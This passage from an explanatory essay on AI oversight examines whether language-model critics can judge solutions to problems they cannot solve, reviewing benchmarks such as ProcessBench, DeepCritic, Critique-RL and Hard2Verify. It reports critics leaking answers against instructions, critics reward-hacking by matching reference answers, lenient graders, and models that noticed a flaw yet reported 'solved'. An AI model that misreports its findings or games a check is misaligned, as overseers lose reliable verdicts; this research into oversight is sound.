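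The same explanation doesn't work for o3-mini, which submitted a patch in over 99% of runs with or without a critic and still improved from 19.0% to 29.4%. Its critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, must have given it some useful direction. Gandhi and colleagues do not report how many of the issues the critic could have resolved by itself, so even here it is unclear how many of the extra successes were on issues the critic could not have resolved.

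## Math critics whose feedback contains the answer

A math critic can often give away the answer by writing a single number, while a code critic has to write out a program to leak a whole solution. The clearest documented case is in *DeepCritic*, the study whose critic wrongly rejected a true step about perfect squares. Yang and colleagues compared their critic with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the worked solutions of its larger model, R1. They told this model to stop at the first wrong step and not to give the final answer, but it frequently continued to the end of the solution and produced the correct answer.

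Yang and colleagues decided that this biased their results, because the outcome depended heavily on how well the critic could solve the problems itself. They listed the critic's scores separately, under the label "answer leakage". CTRL's refinement reward gives a code critic an incentive to leak answers, but this critic had no such reward. DeepSeek had trained it to solve problems, and it kept solving them when asked only to find an error.

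### How ProcessBench scores a critic

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

One problem asks for an integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets cos 28°. A critic can refute this claim without knowing that the answer is 152, because at θ = 0 the left side is cos 0° = 1 and the right side is cos 180° = −1.

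The score is called F1. If a is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. A critic that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is zero, although its ordinary average would be 50%. The score a is stricter than the rejection rate, because a critic gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it picks the wrong step as the error.

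Comparing final answers does little to raise a critic's F1 score, because a critic that knows only that the answer should be 152 still has to find the bad step. Many flawed solutions also reach the right answer. In Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, 259 of the 759 flawed solutions do, so a critic that checked only final answers would accept about a third of them, even if it knew every correct answer.

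Even experts seem to struggle to find errors in solutions to problems they can't solve themselves. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise and asked them only to find the first error. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, which made them slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. This evidence comes from annotators' feedback rather than an experiment.

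### Opposite rankings

To train DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,500 long critiques, in which a larger model had checked each step of a solution and then criticised its own check. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for identifying the step with the error (or correctly finding no error) and 0 otherwise. No generator revised its solutions during training, so DeepCritic got no reward for giving away the answer.

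They then gave the critiques to two generators and measured how many problems each got right after revising. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from two years of AIME, an American contest with 30 problems a year. Each AIME problem is therefore worth 1.7 percentage points.

| Critic | Average F1 | 7B generator, MATH500 | 7B generator, AIME | 72B generator, MATH500 | 72B generator, AIME |
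|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.0% | 6.7% | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1 | 72.2% | 8.3% | 76.2% | 13.3% |
| DeepCritic | 67.1 | 77.2% | 11.7% | 82.0% | 15.0% |
| The leaking model | 63.4 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 83.4% | 15.0% |

DeepCritic is better at finding errors, but both generators do better on MATH500 with the leaking model. The F1 average covers the four parts of ProcessBench and two older benchmarks, MR-GSM8K and PRM800K. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the reversal, because DeepCritic also leads 72.9 to 69.9 on the part of ProcessBench that uses MATH problems.

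Leaking is the most obvious explanation, but there are others. A critic that blames the wrong step gets a lower F1 score but may still prompt a successful revision. The leaking model is also less likely to reject correct solutions. It accepted 88.4% of them on the MATH part of ProcessBench, compared with 84.2% for DeepCritic.

Converting the percentages back into problem counts shows where the leaking model's advantage came from. With the 7B generator, the leaking model led to 36 repairs and broke six correct answers, while DeepCritic led to 23 repairs and broke seven. Nearly all of the 14-problem advantage therefore came from extra repairs, as one would expect from leaking. With the 72B generator, the leaking model led to 37 repairs and DeepCritic to 35, but the leaking model broke only five correct answers and DeepCritic broke ten, so most of the seven-problem advantage came from breaking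 fewer correct answers.

The AIME results are weak evidence. The tie at 15.0% is nine problems out of 60 for each critic. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that changing only the random seed gave scores on a single year's AIME a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Yang and colleagues made the generators' output deterministic, which removes some of this noise, but 60 problems is still a small sample.

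### What the leaking model scores alone

If a critic's own answers are better than the generator's revised ones, the overseer is better off asking the critic to solve the problem.

DeepSeek reports that the leaking model scores 92.8% on MATH500 and 55.5% on AIME 2024 (figures reproduced in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). In an independent test, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 94.1% on MATH500, 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025. The two AIME scores average about 46%, or 27 problems out of 60. With the model's critiques, the best generator scores were 83.4% on MATH500 and 15.0% on AIME. Using the critic's own answers instead would have added at least nine points on MATH500 and tripled the AIME score.

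These scores come from different set-ups, so small differences mean little. A third study used the same model as a generator and measured only 84.6% on MATH500, which is still slightly higher than any score achieved with the model's critiques.

The comparison also shows that the generators can't have copied an answer every time. The 7B generator began with 130 wrong answers on MATH500. A critic that solves 92.8% of the set fails on about 36 problems, so it must be able to solve at least 94 of those 130, but its critiques repaired only 36. At the lower solve rate of 84.6%, it could still solve at least 53. So in many cases the critic either approved a wrong answer to a problem it could solve, or objected without supplying an answer that the generator adopted.

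So the model that leaks answers in its critiques isn't just re-solving the problems. If it were, and it solved over 90% of them, it would reject nearly every wrong answer, and its leaks would make almost all of those answers easy to correct. Reading the flawed solution, or being told to critique it, seems to have kept the model from using much of the ability it has when it solves problems alone.

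The case shows that refinement accuracy can favour the critic that is worse at finding errors, and that telling a critic not to reveal the answer isn't enough to prevent leaks. It doesn't show how much leaking matters, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many critiques contained the answer and didn't rerun the test with the answers removed. As with the razor problem, a leaked answer also doesn't prove that the critic re-solved the problem to reach its verdict.

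The critics are also small models from 2025, and stronger models may follow instructions better. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly complied when told to give coding agents only high-level advice.

#### DeepCritic's own leaks

DeepCritic's results also contain leaks. The one complete critique that Yang and colleagues print concerns a solution that gives 3 as the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. The solution's third step claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This is false for n = 0, because 1 × 2 = 2 but 2² leaves a remainder of 4.

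DeepCritic labeled this rule correct. In the same comment, it worked out 2⁸ directly and wrote that "the correct remainder is 1, not 3", although the solution doesn't reach its final answer until the fifth step. It then marked the fourth step as wrong and gave the correct remainder again. This looks very much like a critic that compared final answers and then searched for a step to mark as wrong. It is only one example, but Yang and colleagues chose it to illustrate their method.

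DeepCritic does better than the leaking model on the solve-alone comparison. It started as the same model as the 7B generator, which solved 74.0% of MATH500 in this set-up. With DeepCritic's feedback, the 72B generator reached 82.0%, higher than either generator's starting score. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that a weak critic could supervise a stronger generator.

But leaked answers could also explain this result, as with CTRL's critic and GPT-4o. DeepCritic's feedback led to corrections on 35 of the 115 problems that the larger model got wrong, and a 7B model might be able to solve that many itself. Yang and colleagues don't report DeepCritic's solve rate after training.

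### Learning from a reference solution

SCRIT, a method from much of the team behind RealCritic, gives the critic a correct solution only while it is writing its training data. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong steps when it had only the problem and the candidate solution, which they call "rubber-stamping". It wrote better critiques when they first showed it a correct solution and had it extract the key ideas. They trained the same model on these critiques with the reference solutions removed, so the finished critic works without them.

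A reference solution also makes it easy for the critic to cheat. In some critiques, the critic approved every intermediate step, then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the reference. To remove these critiques, Tang and colleagues had the critic write a corrected solution, and kept the critique only if the model judged the correction to be right. Skipping this filter lowered the trained critic's F1 from 40.2 to 37.2 in a test with 10,000 training examples.

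The filter passed 91.8% of critiques on grade-school problems but only 27.1% on olympiad problems. The critic therefore gets the least training data per attempt where oversight is most difficult. Even when given a correct solution, the model often couldn't write a correction that it then accepted.

Every SCRIT critique ends with a full correction, so the trained critic's feedback includes an answer by design. It improved on its base model by 10.3 points at correcting deliberately wrong solutions (from 39.7% to 50.0%), but by only 1.2 points on the base model's own solutions.

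Tang and colleagues also changed how they scored ProcessBench after noticing that a critic can name the right step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, the critic blamed the same step as the human annotators but then corrected the answer to 22 instead of 12. Tang and colleagues therefore gave credit only if the correction was also right. To offset this stricter rule, they accepted a step next to the one the annotators had marked.

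The new rule excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes a critic that correctly explains an error and can't finish the problem, which is the kind an overseer needs on the unsolved set. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 43.1 on Omni-MATH in the DeepCritic study, which used the original rule, and 20.0 under the new one. On grade-school problems, the scores were 72.2 and 68.9. The prompts differed too, so the comparison is rough, but on hard problems the model seems to have often picked out the faulty step without being able to repair the solution. It is unknown how many of those findings were real diagnoses rather than luck.

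### Rewarding refinement alone

SCRIT uses corrections to filter its data, while CTRL rewards successful revisions directly. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewards like CTRL's teach a math critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. They tried three rewards on grade-school problems: one for a correct revision, one for the change in correctness, and one that gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct. The first two produced critics that broke fewer correct answers but repaired few wrong ones. The third produced a critic that repaired more and broke more. Each critic got better at judging either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

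Their own method first rewards only the verdict. A second stage adds the refinement reward, but keeps some reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic. These are the results on MATH, where the critic and generator start from the same model:

| Method | Verdicts correct, 3B | After revision, 3B | Verdicts correct, 7B | After revision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
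| No critic | – | 36.9% | – | 45.7% |
| Supervised training | 66.5% | 44.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 48.6% | 85.2% | 58.4% |

The 3B generator gets 63.1% of the problems wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would be right 63.1% of the time. CTRL's critic is only six percentage points more accurate.

An ablation by Xi and colleagues isolates the cause better. Starting from the same first-stage critic, they ran the second stage without the verdict reward and the penalty. Verdict accuracy fell from 78.7% to 77.7% on MATH and from 68.2% to 61.6% on AQuA, a multiple-choice test. So refinement rewards alone leave critics poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and can make an accurate critic less accurate, though CTRL still did slightly better than supervised training in the main comparison.

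Critique-RL's second stage still allows critiques to contain the answer. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it grade 600 critiques that had led to corrected solutions. It rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality, but the researchers don't report how many contained the answer.

The Critique-RL study also paired a weaker 7B critic with a generator that had leaked answers as a critic in the DeepCritic study. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, the generator's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.8% with the supervised critic and to 30.4% with Critique-RL. The supervised critic's verdicts were correct only 24.4% of the time, barely better than accepting every answer. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving the generator a second attempt, but the study didn't test a second attempt without feedback.

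On the hardest problems, the critics err by accepting wrong answers, whereas a critic that re-solves the problem would err by rejecting right ones. In a separate experiment on AIME 2025, the generator got 6.67% of the answers right, and the supervised critic's verdicts were also correct 6.67% of the time, the same score as accepting every answer. Critique-RL raised the critic's accuracy to 30.1%, still far below the 93.3% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

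## Whether models can judge answers to problems they cannot solve

A direct test of the argument's third premise would have a critic judge other models' correct and wrong answers to problems that the critic never solves. The critic's J, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, would show whether its verdicts carried any information. The largest studies instead compare averages across models, tasks or levels of difficulty, and those averages have several possible interpretations.

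### Good solvers tend to be good judges

*JudgeBench* (2024) had models choose the correct answer from a pair, then solve the same problems themselves. GPT-4o chose correctly in 56.6% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64.3%. Each model's judging score was close to its solving score, except in coding. There, every model was better at solving the problems than at judging the answers, whereas oversight plans rely on models being better at judging.

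A model can have similar average scores for solving and judging without succeeding at both on the same problems. If it solves 60% of problems and judges 60% correctly, it could be doing both on anywhere between 20% and 60% of them. *S2J* (2025) measured the overlap and found that models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. Models that judge only by re-solving could still make these errors, because a model that solves a problem once may fail when it tries again while judging. To reduce the errors, *S2J* trains the judge to write its own solution before it gives a verdict. This may well help with problems the judge can solve, but it makes the judge rely more on its own solution, which is no use on problems it can't solve.

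Lu and colleagues found a strong correlation across their nine tasks between how accurately models solved a task and how accurately they judged answers to it. Some of this correlation comes from how judging accuracy is measured. A critic that accepts every answer is 90% accurate on a task where 90% of the answers are correct and 30% accurate where 30% are, so its accuracy would match the generators' accuracy without any judgment. Their other measure, verifier gain, is zero for such a critic. Verifier gain was still higher on easier tasks when models judged answers from other model families, but it had essentially no relationship with how easy the task was when they judged their own answers.

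Even a real correlation between solving and judging ability would be weak evidence about how well models judge answers to problems they cannot solve. Larger and better-trained models are better at most things, so good solvers would tend to be good judges even if judging never involved solving.

### What happens as problems get harder

Zhou and colleagues addressed the question more directly by sorting problems by difficulty. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each of their 15 models answered every problem 64 times, and they measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all the models. The same models then judged samples of these answers, chosen so that half were correct where possible.

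The critics accepted fewer correct answers as the problems got harder, in all three subjects and for every family of models. Their rejection rate for wrong answers showed no clear trend.

Re-solving would produce this pattern. In the simple model, a pure re-solver accepts correct answers at its solve rate, s, and rejects wrong answers at a rate of 1 − (1 − s)m, where m is the chance that its own wrong answer matches the generator's. In open-ended mathematics, m might be 0.05. As s falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the acceptance rate falls from 90% to 10%, but the rejection rate falls only from 99.5% to 95.5%.

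On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a solving mistake, and the share was lower on easier problems. This also fits, although the labels came from a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

A critic that checks each step without re-solving the problem could also accept fewer correct solutions as problems get harder, while rejecting wrong ones at the same rate. Suppose it mistakenly objects to 2% of correct steps. It will accept 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 55% of correct thirty-step ones, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions. Its rejection rate for wrong solutions can stay flat because the extra false objections in longer solutions make up for the real errors it misses. If it spots the real error 80% of the time in short solutions and 68% of the time in long ones, it will reject about 82% of wrong solutions of either length. So this pattern is consistent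 with re-solving but isn't enough to show that a critic is doing it.

#### Wrong answers from strong generators

Other results from Zhou and colleagues are hard to explain if the critic only solves the problem and compares answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Such a critic would accept a wrong answer only if it had reached the same answer itself. Even if Qwen2.5-72B solved none of these problems, it would have to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B 83% of the time. That is very unlikely in open-ended mathematics, given that the models Kim and colleagues studied chose the same wrong option only 42% of the time on questions with mostly ten options.

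The critic was much more likely reading the solutions and finding them convincing. Zhou and colleagues looked for surface errors, such as bad arithmetic, self-contradiction or a missing final answer, in 98,782 wrong answers and found that stronger generators made fewer of these errors. A strong generator's wrong solution tends to contain an early slip, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it to the end.

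Critics reject more correct answers when problems are hard, possibly because they fail to solve the problems themselves. When the generator is strong, they accept more wrong answers, apparently because they miss errors when reading them. An overseer checking a strong generator's answers to hard problems can expect both kinds of mistake.

Longer reasoning didn't remove either weakness. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before judging also accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder. Unlike the other critics, they also rejected fewer wrong answers on hard problems.

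The main trends also held when Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt, telling the critic either to solve the problem first or to check the solution step by step. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a stricter prompt, under which the grader must read from the beginning and stop at the first wrong or unjustified step. A critic could follow this instruction without solving the problem, but it could also solve the problem first and then look for a step to mark as wrong.

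#### Hard problems and unsolved problems

A critic may be able to solve a problem that this scale rates as hard, because the scale averages success rates across all 15 models. If three models solve a problem every time and the others never do, its average success rate is 20%, so it counts as hard even for the three critics that always solve it.

For mathematics problems of medium difficulty, the critics' balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which they accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones) rose almost linearly with their ability to solve such problems. For hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 0.65, and for hard questions in the other two subjects it hardly rose. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the critic made little difference on the hardest mathematics problems. Filtering answers with either critic raised accuracy by at most about ten points.

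Zhou and colleagues conclude that reliable judging requires a fairly high level of solving ability, which even their best models lacked on the hard problems. They may be right, but a balanced accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a J of 0.3, which is still useful. The averages also don't show whether that accuracy came from problems that each critic could solve.

### Which tasks have a checking shortcut

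In the study by Lu and colleagues, critics helped most on tasks such as Sudoku and 3-SAT, where judging accuracy was also high relative to solving accuracy. Relative judging accuracy was lower for matrix multiplication, common-sense questions, graduate-level science and two sets of subject-knowledge questions. AIME contest problems followed the same pattern as Sudoku and 3-SAT, but that result is less certain because similar problems may have been in some models' training data.

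The easiest tasks to check have answers that must satisfy many small conditions, each of which the critic can test separately. A finished 9 × 9 Sudoku has 27 rows, columns and boxes, and the grid is wrong if any of them contains the same digit twice. The critic can find a repeated digit without knowing the correct digits, and anybody can confirm the error by looking at the two cells.

A matrix product also has to meet separate conditions, one for each entry. If both matrices are 10 × 10, the product has 100 entries, and each takes ten multiplications. If a critic says which entry is wrong, the overseer can check the objection with just ten multiplications. But a critic that doesn't know where to look may have to check all 100 entries, which takes the same 1,000 multiplications as computing the product. So checking an objection can be easy even when finding one is as much work as solving the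 problem. Freivalds' algorithm lets a critic detect that something is wrong with less computation, but few critics are likely to use it unprompted.

#### Written working as a shortcut

The answer to a contest problem is usually a single number, with no conditions to test, but the working has steps that a critic can check. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a deduction as a path through a network in which each link is a valid inference. The generator has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion, while the critic only has to check the links on one path.

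Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with five plausible inferences at each. A solver then faces 5¹⁰ possible paths, or nearly ten million, but a critic has only ten steps to check. This difference is the best reason to expect a critic to be able to judge some solutions it could never find.

The advantage depends on the generator writing down each step. If it leaves out three steps in a row, the critic may have to search through 5³, or 125, ways to fill the gap. The critic could instead object to the gap itself, but then it will also object to correct solutions that skip steps their writers thought obvious. Research mathematics is full of such gaps, so the advantage is probably smallest on the problems where overseers most want it.

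#### Certificates

There seemed to be no shortcut to checking the 340-euro journey from Lisbon to Warsaw, because nothing on the list of trains showed that a 210-euro journey existed.

A generator can sometimes supply the missing shortcut. Zhou and colleagues mention dual certificates, extra numbers that prove a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible. For train fares, the generator could assign a number to each station, with 0 for Lisbon and 210 for Warsaw. It would choose the numbers so that each train's fare is at least the increase from its departure station's number to its arrival station's number. Any journey from Lisbon to Warsaw must then cost at least 210 euros, because the rises and falls along the way add up to 210. The critic can check this by looking at each train's fare once, without searching for a journey.

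If the generator had proposed the 340-euro journey, it could not have produced valid numbers that gave Warsaw 340, and a critic could have caught any attempt by finding one train that broke the rule. Whether a task has a shortcut therefore depends partly on what the overseer asks the generator to provide. For many tasks, though, nobody knows of a certificate short enough to be useful.

#### Facts

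Factual questions seem to be the clearest case without a shortcut, at least for critics like these, which had no reference book to consult.

In experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues found that models reliably judged facts better than they recalled them, but only over a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. They think this limit explains why Song and colleagues found no such advantage on trivia questions. A model may be able to recognise a fact before it can recall it, much as people can recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. This kind of judging works on questions the model can't answer, but it gives the overseer nothing to check.

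### Steps and whole solutions in frontier mathematics

The results that most seem to contradict the argument come from *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from ten olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Human experts marked 1,080 of the steps, or 58%, as correct.

Each of the three models then judged the steps in its own solutions. For nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that judging a solution tends to be easier than producing it, and that critics may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

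This comparison sets a very low bar. Let c be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and r the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The share it judges correctly is

ca + (1 − c)r.

A critic that accepts every step has a = 1 and r = 0, so it scores c, the same as the generator. A critic scores higher than the generator whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. If fewer than half the steps are correct, even a critic that decides by coin toss scores higher.

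GPT-4.1's scores on the full benchmark imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 14% of wrong ones. It would still have judged 63% of all steps correctly, which is higher than the 58% that were correct. By this comparison, judging counts as easier than solving even for a critic that misses about six out of seven wrong steps.

The marking rule also credits a critic several times for finding one mistake, because the experts marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 5 and every later step depends on that step. The generator has written 40% of the steps correctly. A critic that finds the mistake and applies the rule will judge all ten steps correctly, while a critic that misses it and accepts every step will score 40%.

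#### Claude Sonnet 4 on problems it didn't solve

Verdicts on whole solutions are more relevant to an overseer, who has to accept or reject a proof. Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 solved four of its 72 problems, so nearly all of the benchmark was too hard for it, at least on a single attempt.

Yet Claude was a fairly good judge of the 200 solutions, with a balanced accuracy of 78.2%. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and rejected about 59% of the flawed ones, for a J of about 0.56. A pure re-solver with Claude's solve rate of 5.6% would have accepted only about 6% of the correct solutions. Claude must therefore have used some method other than re-solving, and that method worked on problems it couldn't write complete solutions to.

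Claude itself wrote 68 of the flawed solutions, and its mistakes were the easiest for all three models to catch. Pandit and colleagues report that Claude couldn't identify errors in the two stronger models' solutions, so most of its J seems to come from rejecting weak solutions. It would be much less help to an overseer checking GPT-5, which is where a critic that can't solve the problem would be most valuable. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same weakness with wrong answers from Qwen3-32B.

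#### Models judging themselves

The step-level comparison also has each model judging its own work, which affects the three models differently. Claude's mistakes were the easiest to find and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest. Gemini rejected a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. It also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, compared with 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied least with which model had written the solution.

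Lu and colleagues offer one reason why self-checking adds little. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If a model checked its work while solving, the remaining mistakes are the ones it missed, and a second check by the same model will probably miss many of them too.

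A critic's performance on its own solutions is weak evidence of how well it would judge a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. Measuring that would require separating the verdicts on GPT-5's and Gemini's solutions by whether the critic had solved the problem. Pandit and colleagues report verdicts by generator and solve rates by problem, but don't combine the two.

#### Mistakes that don't require a solution

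Pandit and colleagues examined cases where ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, disagreed with the human experts. One of Gemini's solutions proved an identity for a single input and then treated it as true in general. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

In another, Claude argued that any number that isn't an even integer equals an odd integer plus a fraction between 2/3 and 1, and left out the other cases. The number 0.2 is a counterexample, because it isn't an even integer and subtracting an odd integer from it never leaves a fraction between 2/3 and 1. A reader could see this in a few seconds without knowing how to solve the olympiad problem, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step as well.

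More recently, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found the same leniency, concluding that its model graders fail mainly by giving too much credit rather than by being randomly inconsistent. One proof applied an inductive hypothesis to a case the hypothesis didn't cover. The grader gave it seven out of seven on all 16 attempts, two points above the human grade, so asking the same grader again would not have helped.

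The study's own method, MABGrader, makes the model argue for several different grades. This forces it to make a case against the proof, which it would not otherwise do. A separate call to the model rates each argument, and if two are equally good, the lower grade wins.

This leniency is again the opposite of what we would expect if critics only re-solved the problem. Some of the steps they wrongly accepted can be refuted without solving the problem, so more careful reading might help as well as better solving.

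### Results split by whether the model solved the problem

In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) separated the problems a model had solved from those it had not, which the larger studies did not do. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 800 problems from ProcessBench and recorded whether each model solved the problem and whether it found the first wrong step in a given solution. The models' judging accuracy was 34 to 46 percentage points higher on the problems they had solved. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the argument.

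The other numbers make this result hard to trust. When a solution contained an error, the models identified the right step only 4.7% to 10.0% of the time. GPT-5's F1 score on the grade-school problems was 9.2, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-72B scored 72.2 on that part of ProcessBench in the DeepCritic study.

The models may have numbered the steps from 1, whereas ProcessBench numbers them from 0, which would explain this. In one example, a solution claims that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 quoted this claim and correctly explained that the signs were reversed, but called it step 3. It is step 2 in the benchmark's numbering, so GPT-4 got no credit.

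If many correct diagnoses scored zero for this reason, the models could earn credit almost only by approving correct solutions, so their judging accuracy would mostly measure how many of the solutions were correct. For GPT-5 on the harder problems, this would produce the whole 46-point difference if 79% of the solutions to the problems it solved were correct, compared with 22% of the solutions to the problems it did not solve. Easy problems probably do come with more correct solutions, since the models that wrote the solutions also found those problems easier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared difficulty could affect both results.

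The split between problems GPT-5 solved and problems it failed is also doubtful. GPT-5 was scored as solving only 30.5% of the harder set, which consists of problems from MATH, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.0% of a similar set in the DeepCritic study. GPT-5 probably solved some of the problems it was marked as failing, but gave the answer in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. On the grade-school problems, GPT-5 failed only about ten out of 400 in each run, which leaves very few failures to compare with the successes.

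One example counts against the premise, whatever went wrong with the scores. GPT-4 got the wrong answer when asked for Charisma's total time on meditation and yoga over four weeks, but it approved a correct solution and said that every calculation followed from the problem. A model that judged solutions only by re-solving the problem would have rejected this one, unless it got the right answer on its second attempt. But GPT-4 approved most solutions, so one approval isn't much evidence.

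#### Impossible engineering problems

The results of *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) contain a better split, though it is not obvious. Yang and Wang tested 14 models, including several from September 2026, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version of each problem is valid, and the other has a single changed value or assumption that makes the situation impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Two independent methods had to agree on every answer.

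Models that solved more problems generally rejected more of the impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate test problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible versions, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only seven. Of the two models that solved none of the 25, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two impossible versions, and gpt-oss-120b rejected ten but also rejected 14 valid problems, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

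Yang and Wang later changed the reply format for four Claude models. Instead of "solved" or "cannot solve", the models could answer "solved" or "flawed", and had to name the flaw. The published totals make it possible to work out what happened on the pairs whose valid version the model failed to solve. Opus 5 solved every valid version, which leaves three models:

| Model | Valid versions not solved | Impossible versions of these rejected | Valid versions wrongly rejected |
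|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 of 30 | 11 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 of 16 | 8 | 2 |

Together, the models rejected 24 of 25 impossible versions and wrongly rejected four of the 25 valid ones. J, the first rate minus the second, is 0.80 on problems that the models hadn't solved.

This is a small sample, covering one company's models and five types of problem, and it concerns flawed questions instead of flawed answers. Still, it shows that a model can reliably recognise when something about a problem is impossible, even when it fails to solve the problem.

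The likely reason is that finding a contradiction takes less than a full solution. In one type of problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The correct calculation shows that the left end rises by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. To solve the valid problem, a model has to get several quantities right to within about 1%. To see that the gauge reading is impossible, it only has to work out that the end rises. A model that calculated a rise of 3 mm or 4 mm would get the valid problem wrong but could still detect the contradiction.

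A critic could treat a wrong answer in the same way, calculating only enough to show that the answer is out of range. This is still partial re-solving, and it can only catch errors that are large compared with the error in the critic's own estimate. If the generator had said that the end rises by 3.6 mm, a critic with a rough estimate of 3 to 4 mm would have had no basis for rejecting it.

The reply format mattered at least as much as solving ability. In runs at about the same time with the original format, Opus 4.8 rejected the impossible versions of only eight of the 24 problems it solved and one of the six it didn't. The new format may have prompted the models to look for flaws as well as letting them report any they found. It also led three of the four models to solve fewer valid problems.

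Sometimes a model noticed the flaw but its verdict didn't show it. In the first round of tests, three recent Claude models together failed to reject 12 impossible versions. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected version of the problem, but every one gave the status as "solved". A program that read only the status would have missed all 12 flaws.

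## What an overseer gains from a critique

A critic that has found an error still has to communicate it to an overseer who can't solve the problem. In the counting question, where the generator answered 53 instead of 47, the overseer might receive "The answer is 47" or "15 is on both lists, so you counted it twice". Both comments are correct, and either could lead the generator to a correct revision. But the second is much more useful to the overseer, who can check whether 15 is on both lists without solving the problem.

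### A rival answer and a checkable objection

If the critic says "The answer is 47" when the generator answered 53, the overseer has two numbers and would have to do the counting herself to find out which is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator and the critic each solve 60% of such problems independently, and that two wrong answers match one time in five. When the two models disagree, each is right 39% of the time, and both are wrong the rest of the time. The overseer should therefore lower her confidence in 53 from 60% to 39%, but she has no reason to prefer 47.

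If the overseer knew that the critic was a much better solver than the generator, she could trust the critic's judgment. She would then be relying on the critic's track record, which she can establish only on problems whose answers somebody knows.

The number 15, by contrast, is a witness. Once she has checked it, she knows that 53 is wrong, however unreliable the critic has been, though she still doesn't know the right answer.

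Sometimes a rival answer is itself proof that the original answer is wrong. If a critic tells the woman in Lisbon about the 210-euro journey, she can look up the fares and confirm that it is cheaper than the 340-euro one. The generator's answer was supposed to be the cheapest journey, so a single cheaper one is enough to refute it.

### Why a leaked answer can help the generator

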